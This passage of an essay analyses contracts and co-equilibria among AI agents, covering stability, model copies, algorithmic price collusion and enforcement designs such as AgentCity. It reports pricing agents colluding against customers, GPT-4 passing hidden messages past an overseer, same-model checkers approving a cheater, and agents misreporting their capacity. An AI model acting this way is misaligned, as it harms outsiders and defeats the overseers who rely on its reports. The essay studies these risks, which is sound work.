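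| Experiment | Does each agent choose whether to accept the terms? | Can agents break the terms? | Can an agent secure its own goal alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | yes | no | no |
| Megabike | yes | yes, but the results don't cover it | no |
| GovSim | informally, in conversation | yes | no |
| Artificial Leviathan | yes | no | no |
| free information | no, the instructions set them | yes | no |
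| public goods | there are none | – | yes, if 20 tokens are enough |
| Rehm's fishery | no, a majority decides | no, software carries out the laws | no |

A suitable test could be quite small. Suppose three language-model agents each have a job to finish by morning, and each has a machine that can do it in time. They also share the goal of copying an archive, which succeeds only if each of them copies a third. The experimenter offers one of two contracts:

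| Contract | If all keep it | If one agent keeps it and the others don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe:** finish your own job, then copy your third. | All jobs finished, archive copied | Its job is finished. |
| **Exposed:** lend your machine to a neighbour for copying, then get it back for your own job. | All jobs finished, archive copied | Its job may fail. |

Both contracts lead to the same result if everyone complies, but only the safe one is a co-equilibrium. An agent that refuses to sign can still finish its own job, whichever contract is offered. Agents would be instructed to put their own job first and the archive second, while a control group would be told only about the job. After signing, every agent would be free to do as it liked.

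Agents that fit Enqvist and Goranko's assumptions would sign and keep the safe contract but refuse the exposed one. Agents that sign both trust their partners or like to cooperate. Agents that sign the safe contract and then skip the copying care only about their own jobs, unless they no longer expect the others to do their part.

An experimenter could script partners to sign and then deviate, to test whether an agent's own job stays safe. The experimenter could also make copying slightly risky for that job, to see whether the agent stops helping, as the ranking of goals implies. Software could carry out parts of the plan, as in the experiment with free information, to separate unwilling agents from incompetent ones. Each version of the experiment would need several wordings, because a single sentence had such a large effect on Rehm's voters.

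## How stable is a society of AI agents under such a contract?

Enqvist and Goranko call the existence of a co-equilibrium "an important criterion for stability" of a society of individually rational agents. How far they are right depends on what "stable" means. Take the robots Red, Blue and Green, which deliver parcels along private corridors and have agreed to park in their bays at night so that the fire exit stays clear. Their agreement could be stable in three senses:

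| Meaning of "stable" | Does a co-equilibrium provide it? |
|---|---|
| No agent wants to leave the plan. | Partly. Leaving can't serve an agent's own goal better, but an agent that cares about nothing else has no reason to stay. |
| No agent is harmed if others leave. | Yes, as far as the agent's own goal is concerned. |
| The societal goal survives if some agents leave. | No. |

Enqvist and Goranko argue that groups have no interest in leaving either, because a co-equilibrium satisfies everyone. This is true only if groups have no goals beyond those of their members and of the whole society. Suppose Red and Blue belong to one firm, which wants their parcels to arrive on the same day. The contract guarantees that both parcels arrive eventually, but the definition of a co-equilibrium leaves out the firm's joint goal, so the pair may prefer a plan of its own. Enqvist and Goranko cover this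 case with a separate notion, calling a plan *coalitionally stable* if no group that misses its joint goal can reach it by deviating together.

A designer who wants the societal goal to survive a deviation can ask for more in the same logic, by giving that goal to smaller groups as well. Let θ mean that the exit is clear at midnight, and let φ with a robot's initial stand for that robot's own goal:

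> ⟨[{R, B} ▷ θ; {R, G} ▷ θ; {B, G} ▷ θ; R ▷ φ_R; B ▷ φ_B; G ▷ φ_G]⟩

The formula is true if any two robots that follow the plan keep the exit clear, whatever the third does. It is false in this building because any robot can block the exit alone. It becomes true if two robots can always tow the third into its bay and lock it in. To tolerate *k* deviators among *n* agents, we give θ to every group of *n* − *k* agents. With 20 agents, there are 20 such groups for one deviator and 190 for two.

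The word "existence" in Enqvist and Goranko's claim also needs care, because a society may have several co-equilibria and its agents may follow different ones. Suppose one plan sends Red to bay 1 and Blue to bay 2, and another does the reverse. If Red follows the first and Blue the second, both head for bay 1 and one is left in the aisle, even though both have delivered their parcels and meant to keep the exit clear. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this *miscoordination*, meaning that agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal.

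A society can also last without a co-equilibrium. The three agents that share a server may use it for years without a crash, since none of them gains by crashing it. A co-equilibrium is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting order, but it is a good test of whether agents can take part without having to trust each other.

### Agents that come and go, goals that change

Enqvist and Goranko's model fixes the set of agents in advance, but an agent's departure causes little trouble for those that remain. If Green's firm withdraws Green, Red and Blue deliver as before, because their strategies already work even if Green does nothing. Only the societal goal can go unmet, for instance if Green was supposed to clear rubbish from the exit.

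Arrivals are more dangerous. Suppose a fourth robot, Yellow, has no corridor of its own and starts using Red's. Red's strategy was safe against anything Blue and Green could do, which did not include entering that corridor. Red has now lost its protection, even though everyone who signed the contract still complies with it.

We can prepare for new agents joining by including empty places in the model from the start and treating each as an agent that may do whatever a newcomer could do. If a contract exists under these conditions, it still protects its members when newcomers fill those places. But fewer contracts exist under these conditions, and they don't cover actions the designer failed to foresee.

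A change of goal mostly hurts the agent whose goal has changed. If Red's firm starts promising delivery by noon, the slow corridor may no longer be good enough, and Red may have to break the plan. Blue and Green remain safe because their strategies never depended on what Red wanted.

For the same reason, an agent can't endanger the others' goals by lying about its own. But its lie can still shift work onto them or make the plan fail. Suppose clearing the exit takes ten minutes a night, and Red and Blue could each spare ten. To save power, each reports that it can spare only four and hopes that the other will do the rest. The planner then has only eight minutes to assign, so it concludes that no contract exists.

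In bargaining, an agent that demands better terms risks a refusal, and if it doesn't know what the other side would accept, it will sometimes demand too much. Hammond and colleagues point to a classic result in economics that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation of a good private, it can be impossible to guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain. They warn that more capable AI may not solve this, because the cause is conflicting incentives, not a lack of skill. One remedy they describe is to let agents reveal private information on condition that it won't be used against them. This may be easier for programs than for people, because another program can inspect their code.

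### Limited sight, prohibitions and mistakes

The model also assumes that agents see everything that happens and remember it. The sheep at the river, for example, can follow their safe plan only if they see what the wolves chose. In thick fog they couldn't tell whether a wolf had boarded, so they would be no better off than if everyone moved at once.

In 2023, Goranko listed imperfect information among the main open problems for logics of this kind, along with the obligations, permissions and prohibitions that socially responsible agents have to respect. A prohibition can take away a safe strategy. If Red's corridor closes and the only other reliable route leads through a fire door that robots may not use, Red has no safe strategy unless it breaks the rule. Prohibitions on the other agents can make Red safer, but only if those agents obey them.

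Mistakes are easier to analyse. The contract protects the other agents' goals from an agent that errs, just as it does from any other deviator. The agent that errs loses this protection, because the contract covers only agents that follow it. If Red takes a wrong turn into the narrow aisle and meets Blue there, the plan no longer guarantees that Red will reach its goal.

A societal goal that depends on every agent is more likely to fail as the society grows. Suppose each robot fails to park properly on 1 per cent of nights, independently of the others. Three robots will all park properly on 97 per cent of nights, but a hundred will do so on only 37 per cent. So even if every member is well-meaning, a large society needs a goal that can still be met when a few members fail.

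### Copies of one model

Many AI agents will not fail independently. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can duplicate an AI system very cheaply and so spread the cost of training over millions of copies. They list correlated failures of similar agents among the risks of large networks. In the table, a hundred agents each fail on 1 per cent of nights, and the copies all fail on the same nights:

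| Failures the societal goal can survive | Nights it is met, independent agents | Nights it is met, identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 99% |
| 1 | 74% | 99% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 99% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 99% |

Copies do better than independent agents when a single failure is enough to ruin the goal, because their failures are concentrated in a few nights. But copies don't benefit when the goal can survive more failures. If it can survive five, the risk almost disappears for independent agents, while a society of copies still fails one night in a hundred because all hundred robots are in the aisle at once.

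A co-equilibrium protects the individual goal of an agent that follows the plan, even when all the others deviate together. If 99 of 100 robots go wrong at once, the one running different software still delivers its parcels, whereas a guarantee against, say, five deviators would not cover this case. If the fault affects all 100 robots, however, none of them is following the plan, so it protects none of them.

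Similarity can also help agents keep a contract. In the wider aisle, which one robot can't block, robots that were each sure the others would park could block the exit together. But a robot that knows the others are its copies might reason that they will probably do whatever it does, so it is choosing between an empty aisle and a full one. Hammond and colleagues describe the same reasoning in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, where it favours cooperation. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since the robot's choice doesn't cause the others' choices.

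### Too many agents to plan for

The number of joint moves grows so fast with the number of robots that nobody can search through all the plans for a hundred of them. It is easier for Red to check that its own goal is safe, because it needs to know only what the others together could do to it. If they can't enter its corridor, Red can check its own strategy without modelling them individually. But the search for a combination of safe strategies that meets the societal goal becomes unmanageable.

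Sometimes a designer can split the shared goal into parts. Suppose a hundred robots may draw at most 500 kilowatts between them. If each robot can guarantee its deliveries on 5 kilowatts, giving each a quota of 5 produces a contract without any joint search. Quotas waste some power, because a robot that needs 6 kilowatts can't borrow from one that needs 3, and they fail if any robot can't make its deliveries within its share. Goals such as "no two robots are ever in the same aisle" are harder to split.

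### Contracts that harm outsiders

Everything so far has taken the societal goal to be a good one. But "societal" here means only that the agents in the contract share it, and people outside may suffer from it. Two shops let software agents set their prices each day. These are the daily profits, A's first:

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **A prices low** | 15, 0 | 5, 5 |

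Suppose each agent's own goal is a long-run average of at least 5, and their shared goal is a long-run total of 20. Both agents playing grim is a co-equilibrium, as in the endless cap game. Here, grim means pricing high until the other agent undercuts, then pricing low from then on. Agents who follow this plan also form a cartel, which makes customers pay higher prices.

Hammond and colleagues define collusion, roughly, as secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Their main real-world case is the German petrol market, where stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and 9 per cent across all markets with competition. Investigators concluded that the algorithms had probably learned to collude.

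Language models may make collusion easier. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the simpler learning algorithms that researchers studied first often need long training before they reach high prices, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language models also collude, across many wordings of their instructions, and may reach high prices faster.

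That paper also gives a reason for hope. Most experiments pair identical or nearly identical agents, but real firms differ, and collusion is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. In the example of the two shops, an agent that undercuts gets 15 today and 5 a day afterwards, instead of a steady 10. Undercutting pays if the agent values tomorrow's profit at less than half of today's, and one such agent is enough to bring prices down.

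Collusion also threatens AI safety methods in which one AI system checks or challenges another, because these methods depend on the two not cooperating. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, without being trained to do so, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time.

Someone outside the contract has to impose rules on it to protect outsiders, such as the shops' customers. Adding the customers as agents whose goal is to buy at a competitive price doesn't help. They don't set the prices, so they have no safe strategy, and no co-equilibrium exists whether the shops collude or compete. Checking for a co-equilibrium therefore can't distinguish collusion from competition. Writing low prices into the societal goal doesn't help either, because the shops have no reason to adopt a goal that costs them money.

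### Rules and enforcement in open economies

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested two ways of imposing such rules. Pairs of language models ran firms that decided how much of several products to make, with prices falling as supply rose. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each specialises and faces little competition, but nobody told the models to do this. The researchers ran the experiment 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a prompt that banned collusion, and a public set of rules with automatic enforcement.

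To enforce the rules, one program checks the public market results for evidence of collusion, and another applies sanctions from a published list, which also sets out how a firm can return to good standing. A permanent log records each step. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, and a written ban alone did not reliably reduce it. With enforcement, it occurred in 5.6 per cent of runs.

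The enforced rules protect a goal that the firms don't share, which a contract among the firms can't do. The rules don't give a firm a safe strategy for its own profit, because a rival can still flood the market. They may also put a firm at risk of being mistaken for a cartel member when it specialises for innocent reasons. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem.

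Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a complete constitution for agents that belong to different owners and join or leave as they like. It divides power three ways:

- Agents propose and vote on the rules for each project, which become smart contracts on a public blockchain.
- Ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts.
- Humans judge violations, and every agent has a registered human owner who bears the penalty.

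Agents must put up a stake when they register, and a human panel can order the seizure of part of it. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

> chance of detection × stake × share seized > profit from cheating.

If the panel seizes half of a stake of 100 and a violation has a 50% chance of being detected, the expected penalty is 25, which deters an agent that could gain 20 from the violation. If only one violation in ten is detected, the expected penalty falls to 5, which is too low to deter that agent.

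AgentCity only partly gives agents safe strategies. The blockchain prevents an agent from using functions outside its permitted role, so agents don't have to trust each other to stay within their roles. But an agent that has done its work properly can't guarantee its own pay. For valuable tasks, other agents repeat the work to check it and humans settle disputes, so the worker depends on both. If the checking agents all run on the same model as an agent that cheats, they may approve its bad result.

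The societal goal gets more protection than under a co-equilibrium, since the system can freeze a suspect agent before damage spreads. This protection also has limits, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge. The design assumes that most owners act in good faith. It checks for voting blocs by comparing how agents rank proposals, so it may miss small groups or those that coordinate only on important votes. Honest copies of one model might also vote alike and come under suspicion. The system has no defence left if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

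Ruan and Zhang published the design before reporting any results. In their main experiment, they will run 200 agents for 200 rounds. Halfway through, they will add 15 hostile agents and remove the 20 with the best reputations, which should show how well the society copes with arrivals and departures. They estimate that the system at its default settings would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so humans would have to keep adjusting it.

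One argument for relying on enforcement is that the alternatives have done badly. The ban on collusion failed, and Ruan and Zhang also cite a replication of Elinor Ostrom's experiments on shared resources, with language models in place of people. The models used the resource with full efficiency when they could make agreements and punish violations, but failed when they could only talk. Public contracts also let people read the rules that agents follow, even when people can't understand the agents' reasoning.

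However, enforcement supports whatever goal the rules contain, including price fixing. The impatient shop undercuts its rival because it gains 5 today. Under a binding contract with a fine of 6 for undercutting, it would get 9 by undercutting and 10 by keeping the agreed price, so the cartel would hold no matter how impatient its members were. A regulator could spot such a clause in a public contract, but collusion like that of the petrol stations doesn't require one.

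Enforcement can also fail, and agents that depend on it for their own goals can then no longer reach them. If three robots share a fast aisle because a penalty deters each from blocking it, their deliveries stop when the penalty system breaks down. If each robot has a private corridor instead, deliveries continue and only the societal goal, a clear fire exit, is lost. Where designers have the choice, they should use penalties to protect the societal goal and give each agent a way to reach its own goal without relying on penalties.
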